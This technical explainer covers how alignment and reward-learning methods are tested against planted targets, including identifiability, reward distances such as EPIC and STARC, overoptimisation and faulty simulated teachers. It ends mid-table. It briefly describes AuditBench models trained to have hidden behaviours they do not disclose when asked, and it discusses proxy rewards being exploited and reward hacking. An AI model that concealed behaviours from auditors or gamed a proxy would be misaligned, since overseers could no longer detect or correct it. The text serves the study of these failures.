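# Testing alignment methods on tasks with a planted known target

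## What a planted target is and how such a test works

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act on people's goals and values. Much of the practical work goes into methods that adjust a system to fit evidence of what people want, such as their choices between two answers to a question. Showing that such a method works requires comparing what the system ends up pursuing with what people actually want, but nobody has a definitive record of what people want to check against.

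Researchers often test alignment methods on a substitute objective that they choose themselves, called the planted target. They hide the target from the method, supply evidence about it, and check how closely the result matches it. The closeness of the match is called recovery.

### Why human values are hard to grade against

Part of the trouble lies in the values themselves. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that preferences drift with experience and that how options are displayed can change which one a person chooses. He also notes that measured preferences may not be transitive, meaning that a person can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No scores for A, B and C can reproduce that cycle. Researchers also disagree about what they are trying to measure. According to *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review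 of the field, the term "value alignment" is so ambiguous that one group can hardly tell whether another group's test scenarios suit its own definition.

In most of machine learning, developers train a model, measure it on a benchmark, and revise it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment lacks this loop. Developers would need to measure whether a deployed model takes a harmful action, and nobody can safely put an advanced system in a position to do serious harm just to find out. People can assess the research instead, but on many of the relevant tasks their assessments contain systematic errors, so their approval does not establish that the research is correct. Most of the follow-up work that Bowkis and colleagues propose needs stand-in tasks with known answers. They suggest tasks that experts can mark but non-experts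 cannot, and finished research projects whose results came out after a model's training data ends.

Even researchers who measure contested values end up checking their methods against reference answers from elsewhere. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) score language models on traits about which reasonable judges disagree, by having the models judge one another's answers. They compared the scores with human judgements and also ran the procedure on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. The procedure reproduced the ranking of the models without access to those answers.

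Planting a target can also reduce the cost of human labelling. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a fixed model because precise measurements would have required too many human labels.

A planted target avoids these difficulties but has a limitation, which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) acknowledged in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained game-playing agents and simulated robots from choices between short video clips. They could grade an agent with a number on tasks with a known reward function, but for tasks without one, such as a backflip, they could only ask a person to judge the result and publish the videos. They noted that their method would be useful for tasks without a reward function, and those are the tasks where the precise grade is unavailable.

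### The four parts of a test

In machine learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose what to do. A language model's policy is the probability it assigns to each possible answer to a prompt. A reward function gives each outcome or action a number, where higher is better. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives reward, and shifts its policy towards the actions that led to higher reward.

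In ordinary reinforcement learning the training procedure has access to the reward, but in a planted-target test the experimenter withholds it and uses it to grade the result. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) use the true reward function to generate preferences, hide it during learning, and then use it to grade the resulting policies. Such a test has four parts: a target, a channel, a method and a score.

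The target can be a formula, a set of correct answers, the outputs of another model, or a behaviour that the experimenter has trained into a model. With a formula, the experimenter knows the target exactly. A trained-in behaviour needs checking, because the training may not have worked. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, released 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, so that others could practise detecting them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a screening of 13 of these models under criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and more often than a control model did, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Seven of the 13 passed. If an auditing method finds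 nothing in one of the other six, the reason may be that the model did not acquire the intended behaviour.

The channel carries evidence from the target to the method. It is often a simulated teacher, a program or model that takes the place of a person and uses the planted target to answer the method's questions. Alongside their human contractors, Christiano and colleagues used a simulated teacher that compared two clips and always chose the one with the higher reward. Other simulated teachers make mistakes at a rate set by a formula, which is meant to make them more like people.

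The method is the alignment technique being tested. Many of the tests concern reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs and a developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two outputs they prefer. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. RLHF usually includes a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. KL divergence is the average, under the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability for each possible answer, and it is zero when the distributions are identical. The penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, where the reward model is more likely to be accurate. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct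 preference optimisation (DPO), which uses no separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly so that preferred answers gain probability relative to rejected ones.

The score measures how much of the planted target the method recovered, and the same target can be scored in several ways. *ABC-Align* (2026) lists three measures for the same planted reward, all on 10,000 held-out pairs: the share of pairs whose winner was correctly predicted, the distance between the learned and planted reward weights, and log-loss, which penalises inaccurate probabilities. Christiano and colleagues instead measured the planted reward the trained agent obtained and compared it with that of an agent trained on the planted reward itself. A related measure is regret, the planted reward lost by following the learned policy instead of the best one.

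### A small example from start to finish

To turn a reward function into choices, an experimenter needs a rule for how a teacher with that reward function would answer. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. For two answers A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B),

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])).

When two options have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. An option with a one-point advantage has a 73% chance, and one with a three-point advantage has a 95% chance. Christiano and colleagues compare this rule to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

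For example, a planted reward might give one point for each correct fact in an answer and subtract one point for every 50 words. Answer A has four correct facts in 100 words, so its reward is 4 − 2 = 2. Answer B has two correct facts in 50 words, so its reward is 2 − 1 = 1. A's reward is one point higher, so a simulated teacher that follows the formula will choose A about 73 times in 100.

The learner receives only the choices. It can infer little from one choice, but after a great many it can estimate the odds and use the formula to work out the gap between the two rewards. Odds of 73 to 27 correspond to a gap of about one point. The learner can recover only this gap from the pair, so the rewards might be 2 and 1, or 102 and 101. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

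The pair also does not show why A is better. A rule that awards half a point per fact and ignores length gives A a one-point advantage. So does a rule that ignores facts and awards one point for every 50 words, even though the planted target penalizes length. To tell these rules apart, the experimenter needs a comparison in which facts and length do not increase together. Suppose answer C contains the same four facts as A but is 150 words long.

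| Rule | A chosen over B | A chosen over C |
|---|---|---|
| Planted: +1 per fact, −1 per 50 words | 73% | 73% |
| +0.5 per fact, length ignored | 73% | 50% |
| +1 per 50 words, facts ignored | 73% | 27% |

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) applies the same idea on a larger scale. Its planted reward depends on truthfulness and instruction-following. The training sets vary in how strongly the two are correlated, and one kind of test set contains only pairs in which they conflict.

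The teacher's mistakes are useful in this example. If the teacher always chose the better answer, A would win every time, and the labels would show that A beats B but not by how much. More pairs would help show that one fact is worth 50 words, but doubling every reward would still produce the same choices. Gao and colleagues, whose simulated teacher always preferred the higher-scoring output, rescaled their learned reward models afterwards because such labels don't record the teacher's confidence.

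### Behaviour, reward values and descriptions

"The method recovered the target" can mean that the trained system behaves as the planted reward specifies, that the learned reward function has the same numbers as the planted one, or that someone can now state the objective in words. A method can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another, and mistaking one kind of success for another causes a good deal of confusion.

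In the following example, a model can behave correctly even when its reward values are wrong. Suppose a language model can answer only A or B, and starts out giving each half the time. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β is found by multiplying each starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's and β = 1, the model should give A 73% of the time and B 27%, a KL divergence of about 0.11 from where it started. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.5, it should give A 88% of the time.

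DPO trains towards this policy and treats β times the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability as the implied reward. With β = 1, the implied reward is 0.38 for A and −0.62 for B, while the planted values were 2 and 1. The individual values are wrong, but the difference between them is right, and the policy behaves exactly as it should under the planted reward. Rafailov and colleagues show that, in general, two reward functions that differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt produce the same preferences and the same best policy.

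Whether the missing constant is harmless depends on the task. If a robot loses one point per step until it reaches an exit, its best policy is to leave as quickly as possible. Adding two points to every step means it gains one point per step instead, so its best policy is never to leave. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot distinguish the two rewards. Knox and colleagues found this kind of unintended bias, towards ending a task or avoiding its end, in small simulated worlds.

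They also describe a larger mismatch, which arises when a teacher judges each clip by how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones rather than by the reward collected in it. The standard method then learns that shortfall, although its output is called "reward". The learned values differ from the planted reward by more than a constant, but an error-free version of the learned function still makes the same policies optimal. The method would therefore pass a test that scored the policy but fail one that scored the reward values.

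Predicting the teacher's choices does not guarantee good behaviour either. If every pair in training and in the held-out test resembles A and B, with facts and words rising together, the rule that rewards length will predict the choices perfectly. This rule is a proxy, a learned or visible score that stands in for the planted target, and problems begin when reinforcement learning maximises it. An answer of 1,000 words with four facts scores 20 on the proxy and −16 on the planted reward. Overoptimisation means maximising a proxy so far that the score on the planted target falls. Gao and colleagues observed it in language models, where the planted score first rose and then declined.

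When a method describes the target in words, the description also has to be useful to a reader. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, planted a reward that combined three objectives stated in plain language. Their method used changes in a model's answers during training to infer a weighted list of written objectives. A fresh model trained on that list earned more than 90% as much of the planted reward as the original model, which is a measure of behaviour. In a separate study, they showed people sample answers selected to illustrate an objective and asked them to pick that objective from four options. People chose correctly 39.9% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

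In AuditBench, an auditor has to recover a description of a model's behaviour, not the behaviour itself. Each model already has the behaviour and shows it when given the right prompt, but does not disclose it when asked directly.

### The main designs

Researchers have filled in the four parts in several ways. Apart from the method, which varies within each design, the common arrangements look like this:

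| Design | Planted target | Channel | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated teacher in a game or robot simulator | The task's own reward function | Comparisons or other feedback computed from it | Planted reward earned |
| Gold reward model | The scores of a fixed reward model that plays the part of human judgement | Its choices between pairs of outputs | Gold score as optimisation proceeds |
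| Known ranking or principles | A ranking of outputs, or a set of written principles | Preferences generated from it | Agreement with the ranking or principles |
| Visible and hidden scores | A true score that the system never receives | A visible score that can diverge from it | The hidden score |
| Weak supervisor | Correct answers to a set of questions | A weaker model's imperfect labels | Performance gap recovered: the share of the gap between the weak supervisor and a fully supervised strong model that the method closes |
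| Model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known behaviour | That behaviour | Access to the model | Whether an auditor identifies it |

Other work examines the tests themselves. Some researchers compare simulated teachers with real people, and others look for wrong rewards that still pass. It is harder to determine how far a good result carries over to human values, which may not come from any reward function. Before running an experiment, researchers can also use mathematics to settle whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out the planted target, a property called identifiability.

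## What theory says can be recovered

In the example with answers A and B, the choices determined the gap between the two rewards but not the rewards themselves, so no method could have recovered the rewards from those choices. A method that returns reward values different from the planted ones may therefore have extracted all the information in the evidence.

### Reward functions that produce the same data

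*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) represents a data source as a function f that maps a reward function R to f(R), the data that a teacher with that reward function would supply given unlimited questions. For noisy comparisons, f(R) is a list of probabilities, one for each pair of options. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can distinguish R₁ from R₂. Grouping reward functions that produce the same data gives the source's invariance partition. A method that fits the data perfectly may return any reward function in the planted reward's group, so the data identify the planted reward only if its group has no other members.

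Their results concern tasks with finitely many states and actions. At each step the agent takes an action in its current state and moves to a new state, which can depend on chance. The reward may depend on the action and both states. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away is worth 90% of the same reward now. For several kinds of evidence, the table shows what remains unknown about the reward in such tasks even when the evidence is unlimited, besides the rewards for steps that can never happen.

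| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by an agent that always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the agent visits |
| Demonstrations by an agent that makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Potential shaping (explained below), and how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
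| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Nothing |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments of any length | At least the scale of the reward; in some tasks, everything except the order of the single-step rewards and which of them are zero |

Optimal demonstrations reveal little. Someone who watches a driver always take the motorway learns that the motorway is best for that driver, but not how much better it is than the other roads. A driver who sometimes takes the wrong road reveals more, provided that how often each mistake happens depends on how bad it is.

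The apparently complete success in the fourth row of the table depends on demanding assumptions. The teacher's errors must follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and the learner must see each comparison often enough to know its probability. The teacher must also compare fragments of different lengths, including a single step against no step, which fixes the value of that step relative to zero. When all clips have the same length, as in the earlier robot example, the learner cannot detect a constant added to every step's value. Skalse and colleagues leave the general effect of limits on clip length to future work.

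### Two rewards that no comparison separates

Potential shaping adds a bonus for entering some states and takes it back when the agent leaves. The experimenter, or an imperfect learner, picks any number Φ(s) for each state s, with zero for states that end the task. The new reward for moving from s to s' is

r' = r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Take a task with three states: Start, Hall and Exit. The agent can go straight from Start to Exit or pass through Hall. Let γ = 0.9, and let the potentials be 2 for Start, 10 for Hall and 0 for Exit.

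| Step | Planted reward r | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | Shaped reward r' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to Exit | 4 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 2 |
| Start to Hall | 0 | 9 − 2 = 7 | 7 |
| Hall to Exit | 5 | 0 − 10 = −10 | −5 |

The shaped reward looks very different from the planted one, since it rewards the agent for entering the hall and penalizes it for leaving. Under the planted reward, the direct route is worth 4 and the route through the hall is worth 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Under the shaped reward, the direct route is worth 2 and the hall route is worth 7 − 0.9 × 5 = 2.5. Shaping lowers the value of both routes by 2 points, the potential at Start. On the hall route, the 9 points gained on entering the hall cancel the points lost on leaving it, which also come to 9 after discounting. The hall route is still better by half a point, so a Bradley–Terry teacher who compares complete routes picks it 62% of the time under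 either reward.

Shorter clips would distinguish the two rewards. If the teacher sees only the first step of each route, Exit scores 4 points higher under the planted reward, while Hall scores 5 points higher under the shaped reward. Whether a teacher's choices identify the planted reward can therefore depend on where the experimenter cuts the clips, even when the teacher's values stay the same.

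Language models have the simpler ambiguity that Rafailov and colleagues described, in which a constant is added to the rewards of all the answers to one prompt. Suppose the planted reward gives 5 and 3 to two answers to a medical question, and 2 and 1 to two poems written for another prompt. A learned reward that subtracts 6 from every medical answer gives −1 and −3 and leaves the poems unchanged. The gap within each prompt stays the same, at 2 points for the medical answers and 1 for the poems.

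The constant matters when someone compares scores across prompts. A developer who keeps the two highest-scoring of these four answers as training examples would keep both medical answers under the planted reward and both poems under the learned one. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a method for learning preference strength, states that scores can be meaningfully compared only between items linked by a network of comparisons. In a real reward model, each prompt and answer is usually new, so the link has to come from similar training examples. The constant for an isolated prompt then depends on how the reward model happens to generalise.

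### When the ambiguity is harmless

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the developer will use the reward. Skalse and colleagues represent that use as another function, g, which might, for example, take a reward function and return its best policy. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if any two rewards that produce the same data also produce the same result, that is, if f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). By this standard, most of the data sources they study are good enough for finding an optimal policy in the environment that supplied the data.

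When outcomes depend on chance, error-free comparisons can fail to identify the best choice. Suppose a teacher always ranks outcome A above B and B above C. The rewards could be 10, 6 and 0, or 10, 4 and 0. An agent choosing between B for certain and an even chance of A or C should take B in the first case, because the gamble is worth only 5 on average, and should gamble in the second. The teacher's ranking is the same in both cases, so it can't determine which choice is right. If the teacher instead made errors according to the Bradley–Terry model, the error rates would distinguish the two cases.

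A change of environment can also turn a harmless ambiguity into a harmful one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who prefers A to B to C and a learner that has B and C reversed. An agent following the learned order goes to A, so nobody notices the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. Potential shaping is safe here because it preserves the optimal policies in every environment. Gleave and colleagues note that any other additive change will alter the optimal policies for some reward and some environment.

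Chance outcomes make the problem worse. Suppose an action is equally likely to succeed or fail, and the planted reward gives 10 for success and 0 for failure. A learned reward of 5 for either outcome has the same average, so demonstrations in this environment cannot distinguish the two rewards. A safe alternative worth 7 is better than the action under both. If the chance of success rises to 90%, the action is worth 9 under the planted reward but 5 under the learned one, so an agent trained on the learned reward wrongly chooses the safe alternative. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when a data source cannot detect such a redistribution of reward, the learned reward may take any value for actions whose outcome probabilities have changed. The proof requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome and not just on the action itself.

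Combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity when each rules out rewards that the other allows. But in a single environment, most of the sources in the table fail to rule out similar sets of rewards, so Skalse and colleagues suggest gathering data from several environments instead.

### When the model of the teacher is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the learner knows how the teacher's answers depend on the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this assumption can never hold exactly for people. Standard models assume that a person discounts the future at a constant rate and is indifferent to risk, but behavioural research finds that people often violate both assumptions. A more accurate model reduces the error. Researchers can try to learn the model from data, but Skalse and Abate cite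 proofs that learning it together with the reward from one stream of behaviour always admits degenerate solutions.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the usual training procedure finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the teacher's true choice probabilities. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, averaged over pairs and weighted by how often the dataset compares each pair. If the teacher follows the Bradley–Terry formula, this recovers the correct probabilities. If not, more data does not correct the mismatch, and the result depends partly on which pairs the experimenter chose to show.

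*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that the result can even reverse a ranking. Xing models a teacher with limited attention, for whom the log-odds of choosing one answer over another equal the true reward gap multiplied by an attention factor, plus a term for habits such as favouring the first option. A choice rate near 50% can then mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much better in a way few people notice.

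For example, suppose answers A, B and C have planted rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A's merits lie in a long derivation that is hard to check, while B is obviously better than C. The teacher prefers A to B 52% of the time, A to C 55% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, so the majority preference is correct for every pair. When every pair appears equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks items by their total wins. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A has 107 wins and B has 121, so the fit puts B first and predicts that B beats A about 55% of the time. If the experimenter had asked the same teacher only about A and B, the fit would have put A first.

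Under the Bradley–Terry model, gaps must add up, which gives a partial check for this kind of error. Here A leads B by 0.08 points on the log-odds scale and B leads C by about 1, so A should lead C by about 1.08, but the direct comparison gives 0.2. Xing found inconsistencies of this type, larger than sampling noise would explain, in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two language models' answers. The check misses some errors. For example, if people simply like short answers, a Bradley–Terry model can fit their choices exactly and count brevity as part of the reward. Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot in general separate reward, attention and habit. If attention falls to a tenth, a learner also needs about a hundred times as many labels to find out which of two answers is better.

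If the simulated teacher and the learner use the same formula, a planted-target test contains no error of this kind. Its results show how well a method works when its assumptions about the teacher are true.

### Measuring the distance to a planted reward

The difference between a learned reward and the planted one is a poor measure of recovery. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying a reward by a large number moves it far from the original without changing the behaviour it leads to, while a tiny reward and its negative are very close but lead to opposite behaviour.

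The most common alternative is to train a policy on the learned reward and measure the policy's regret under the planted reward. This gives the actual loss for one policy in one environment, and it requires only the planted reward and a training run. Gleave and colleagues object that it confuses errors in the learned reward with failures of policy training, since a correct reward can score badly when the training algorithm fails to optimise it. A wrong reward can also pass the test, as with the user whose agent never had to choose between B and C.

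Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance that needs no training, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). The first step replaces each reward function with a standard version, using averages over states and actions to cancel any potential shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')],

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S' and actions A. The experimenter then draws many possible steps from a chosen "coverage distribution" and computes ρ, the correlation between the two standardised rewards over those steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scale, about 0.22 for a correlation of 0.9, and 1 for exact opposites.

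A small EPIC distance limits the regret of the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. The bound is

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖₂ × distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the planted reward and K measures how badly the coverage distribution neglects the steps that the optimal policies take. If a policy spends half its time on a step that makes up 1% of the sample, K is at least 50. The calculation requires no knowledge of how actions lead to new states, so the bound can cover environments that the experimenter has never run, as long as the sample covers the steps taken there.

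Gleave and colleagues compared learned rewards with a planted reward in a maze where a simulated point had to go around a wall. They measured the distance between rewards using data from random movement. A reward learned from comparisons was 0.07 from the planted reward, and policies trained on it earned −5.57, against −5.19 for policies trained on the planted reward. Two rewards learned from demonstrations were 0.57 and 0.78 away, and policies trained on them earned −27.3 and −30.7.

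They also built a reward to defeat the measure. It matched the planted reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gave more reward than the goal did. Its distance from the planted reward was 0.017 when measured on random movement, smaller than that of the good reward learned from comparisons, and 0.00005 when measured on an expert's runs. Yet policies trained on it performed badly, with a return of −30.4. A sample that mixed expert and random movement reached the spot often enough to give a distance of 0.397. An experimenter who doesn't know where the error is can only try to sample broadly.

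Skalse and colleagues designed STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances between rewards, partly in response to EPIC. A STARC distance removes the effects of potential shaping and of how reward is divided among chance outcomes, rescales both rewards to the same size, and then measures how far apart they are. It is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove an upper and a lower bound on the worst possible regret, both proportional to the distance. Optimising the learned reward therefore loses little true reward when the distance is small, while a large distance means that some choice between policies based on the learned reward would lose a lot.

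They criticize EPIC on both bounds. EPIC's upper bound grows with the size of the individual rewards, which may have little to do with the gap between the best and worst policies. For example, rewards can be in the hundreds while the agent has so little influence that the best and worst policies differ by half a point. Losing half a point is then the worst possible result, yet EPIC's bound can permit it even at a small distance. EPIC also lacks a lower bound, because it can assign a positive distance to rewards that rank all policies identically.

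Gleave and colleagues had already noted that no distance can have a lower bound that holds in every environment, since in some environments the agent's actions make no difference. STARC has such a bound because it applies to a particular environment, so the experimenter must know how actions change the state or at least be able to sample the results. EPIC is less precise, but its result carries over to other environments.

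On 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the version of STARC closest in form to EPIC had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. In a continuous robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimates ranked five hand-made rewards correctly, but a reward that differed from the original only by shaping was estimated to be about 0.9 away, when the true distance was 0, so at this scale the ranking is more useful than the estimated distances.

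### Training a second policy on the learned reward

Many reward-learning methods train a policy and a reward model together. The policy produces behaviour, a teacher compares pieces of it, the comparisons improve the reward model, and the policy trains on the new version. Because the finished policy also trained on all the earlier versions, its good behaviour does not show that a new policy could learn the task from the final reward model alone.

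McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They froze the learned reward, trained a new policy on it from a random start, and graded that policy on the planted reward. In HalfCheetah, a simulation in which a two-legged body learns to run, they varied the original policy's training from 1 million to 8 million steps and kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. The longer the original policy trained, the more planted reward it earned and the less the new policies earned. A conventional evaluation, which grades only the original policy, would therefore have chosen the reward models that produced the worst new policies.

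The decline likely came from the training data. In the longest runs, most clips came from a policy that already ran well, so the reward model was trained on few examples of the movement between bad and good running, which an untrained policy has to learn from. McKinney and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and a small grid task did not show the same decline.

An experiment in a two-room grid showed more clearly how a reward model can mislead a new policy. The planted reward was for staying in the inner room, so the original policies rarely visited the outer one, and the reward model could assign it almost any value. New policies trained on a single reward network sometimes did much better than the originals, but almost as often they did much worse and got almost no reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, the spurious high values in the outer room shrank, and every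 new policy did at least as well as its original. The original policies performed about the same with one network or five, so testing only those policies would have shown no benefit from averaging.

The rewards learned from demonstrations in the maze experiment failed in the same way. The policies that Gleave and colleagues had trained alongside those rewards earned −5.43 and −5.05, close to the planted optimum and far above new policies trained from scratch on the same rewards. This failure matters to a developer who plans to reuse the reward with a stronger training algorithm or another agent, but not to one who only needs the policy trained alongside it.

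### Low error and high regret

A reward model can also have low error on the data and still produce a policy with high regret. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call this an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*.

Suppose that 99% of a language model's answers are worth 5 points and the reward model scores them correctly. The remaining 1% are all the same flawed answer, which is worth 0 but which the reward model scores at 10. The reward model's average error is only 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, which looks excellent on a test set. But a policy that maximises the learned reward will give the flawed answer every time and earn 0 points instead of 5.

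A KL penalty helps, but how much depends on where the error lies. The flawed answer rises from 1% of the output to 60% at β = 1 but only to 11% at β = 2, by the formula for the best penalised policy. If the flawed answer instead makes up 0.1% of the original output and the reward model scores it at 100, the average error is still 0.1, but at β = 2 the policy gives it almost always.

Fluri and colleagues prove that a low enough average error guarantees low regret, but the error may have to be very low. If every possible answer makes up at least 1% of the data, an average error of 0.001 means that no score is wrong by more than 0.1. If the rarest answer makes up one billionth of the data, the same guarantee requires an average error of one ten-billionth. They also prove that, for any fixed error above zero, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret, and that similar problems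 persist under the kinds of penalty used in RLHF.

They describe this as a worst-case analysis. It shows that a reward model with low error can be harmful, but not that ordinary training usually produces such a model. Although the misleading spot in the maze was put there deliberately, the false high values in the two-room grid arose without being designed. This suggests that the worst case can occur in practice, though the grid is a very small task. Judging how often language models run into it requires the measured curves of overoptimisation.

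Prediction accuracy can also mislead. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training with a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can raise the planted reward far more slowly than training with one that misranks nearly every pair that doesn't include one particular good answer. This happens when the accurate model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy currently produces, so reinforcement learning has little signal to learn from.

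One remedy, used in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is to periodically retrain the reward model with extra weight on the comparisons that resemble the policy's current output. The paper reports better results than baseline methods on summarisation and chatbot tasks. The method requires the probability of each answer under the original policy, and it cannot recover information about answers that the original data never contained.

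### Acting on what remains uncertain

Most methods deal with ambiguity by picking one reward that fits the data and treating it as the truth. Some add an assumption to guide the choice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a hand-written reward and corrects it with comparisons. When the teacher prefers the behaviour that scored lower under the written reward, the learner could raise that behaviour's score or lower the other's, and the comparison doesn't show which change is right. The method favours lowering the score of the rejected behaviour, on the assumption that people who write rewards more often make them too generous than too strict. It gives this assumption less weight in later rounds, in case it is false.

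Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, keep every reward that fits the evidence, which they call the feasible set. For each decision the developer could make, they find the worst outcome under any reward in the set, and they recommend the decision whose worst case is least bad. The developer can use the size of that worst case to judge whether the evidence is good enough for the purpose at hand. Unlike EPIC or STARC, this calculation does not use the planted reward.

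In one illustration, a simulated person called Alice values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The task is to estimate how much more Alice would value the objects met by always steering right along a road than those met by always steering left. The planted answer is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the feasible set of rewards allowed any answer from −0.62 to 1.02. The method returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a guarantee that the error was at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward from the set could have given an error of about 1.64.

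The estimate was close to the true value, but the range included zero, so six pieces of feedback were not enough to determine even which way Alice preferred to steer. A conventional method would have returned a single number without showing this uncertainty.

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, covers questions of this type, about how strongly someone prefers one policy to another. They leave many other uses to future work. The guarantee also depends on the feedback being true. Rob-ReL treats each comparison as a fixed constraint, so one mistake by Alice may exclude the planted reward from the feasible set, in which case the worst-case figure no longer applies.

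## Simulated teachers in games and robot control

People often make mistakes when they compare options. Experimenters can measure how much such mistakes affect a trained agent by building chosen faults into a simulated teacher. Most of these experiments use video games and simulated robots, because their software already contains a reward function that can serve as the planted target.

### The standard experiment

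Christiano and colleagues set the pattern in 2017, and later experiments still follow it:

1. The experimenter takes a task with its own reward function, such as a simulated robot that earns points for running forward, and hides the reward from the learner.
2. An untrained policy acts in the task while the software records it.
3. The software picks pairs of short clips from the recording, one to two seconds long in the 2017 experiments. The simulated teacher adds up the hidden reward in each clip and chooses the clip with the higher total.
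4. The software fits a reward model to these choices. It adjusts the model until the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the model's own totals for the two clips, gives the chosen clips a high probability.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on the reward model's scores. The policy then produces new clips, and steps 3 to 5 repeat.
6. The experimenter grades the policy on the hidden reward, usually against a policy trained directly on that reward.

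In the first experiments, 700 comparisons produced policies for eight simulated robot tasks that were nearly as good as those trained on the hidden reward. With 1,400, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the hidden reward, perhaps because the reward model also rewarded behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, which makes a task easier to learn. Atari games were harder. With 3,300 comparisons, the agents came close to those trained on the hidden reward on Pong, but never matched them on Space Invaders or Breakout.

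The task itself can reveal the target. Many robot simulations end an episode when the robot falls over, so a learner could work out that falling is bad without asking the teacher. Christiano and colleagues removed these early endings and added a penalty to the hidden reward instead.

When every question was asked at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it played endless identical volleys. The reward model had learned only part of the planted reward from the early clips.

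### Teachers with faults

A teacher that always picks the higher total is a poor model of a person. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, published a benchmark whose simulated teacher can have one of several faults. The teacher prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[G₁ − G₂])), where G = Σ γ^(H−t) r(t).

Here r(t) is the hidden reward at step t of a clip with H steps. The constant β sets how reliably the teacher follows the totals. At β = 0 the teacher picks at random, and in the limit of infinite β it always picks the clip with the higher total. The discount γ shrinks the rewards at the start of the clip, rather than at the end as is usual, because a person may remember the end best.

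Suppose clip A has rewards (3, 0, 0) and clip B has rewards (0, 0, 2). The totals are 3 and 2, so a perfect teacher chooses A. A short-sighted teacher with γ = 0.5 weights the three steps by 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Clip A is then worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 and clip B is worth 2, so this teacher chooses B.

| Teacher | Rule | Setting in B-Pref | Answer to A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Picks the higher total | β → ∞, γ = 1 | Always A |
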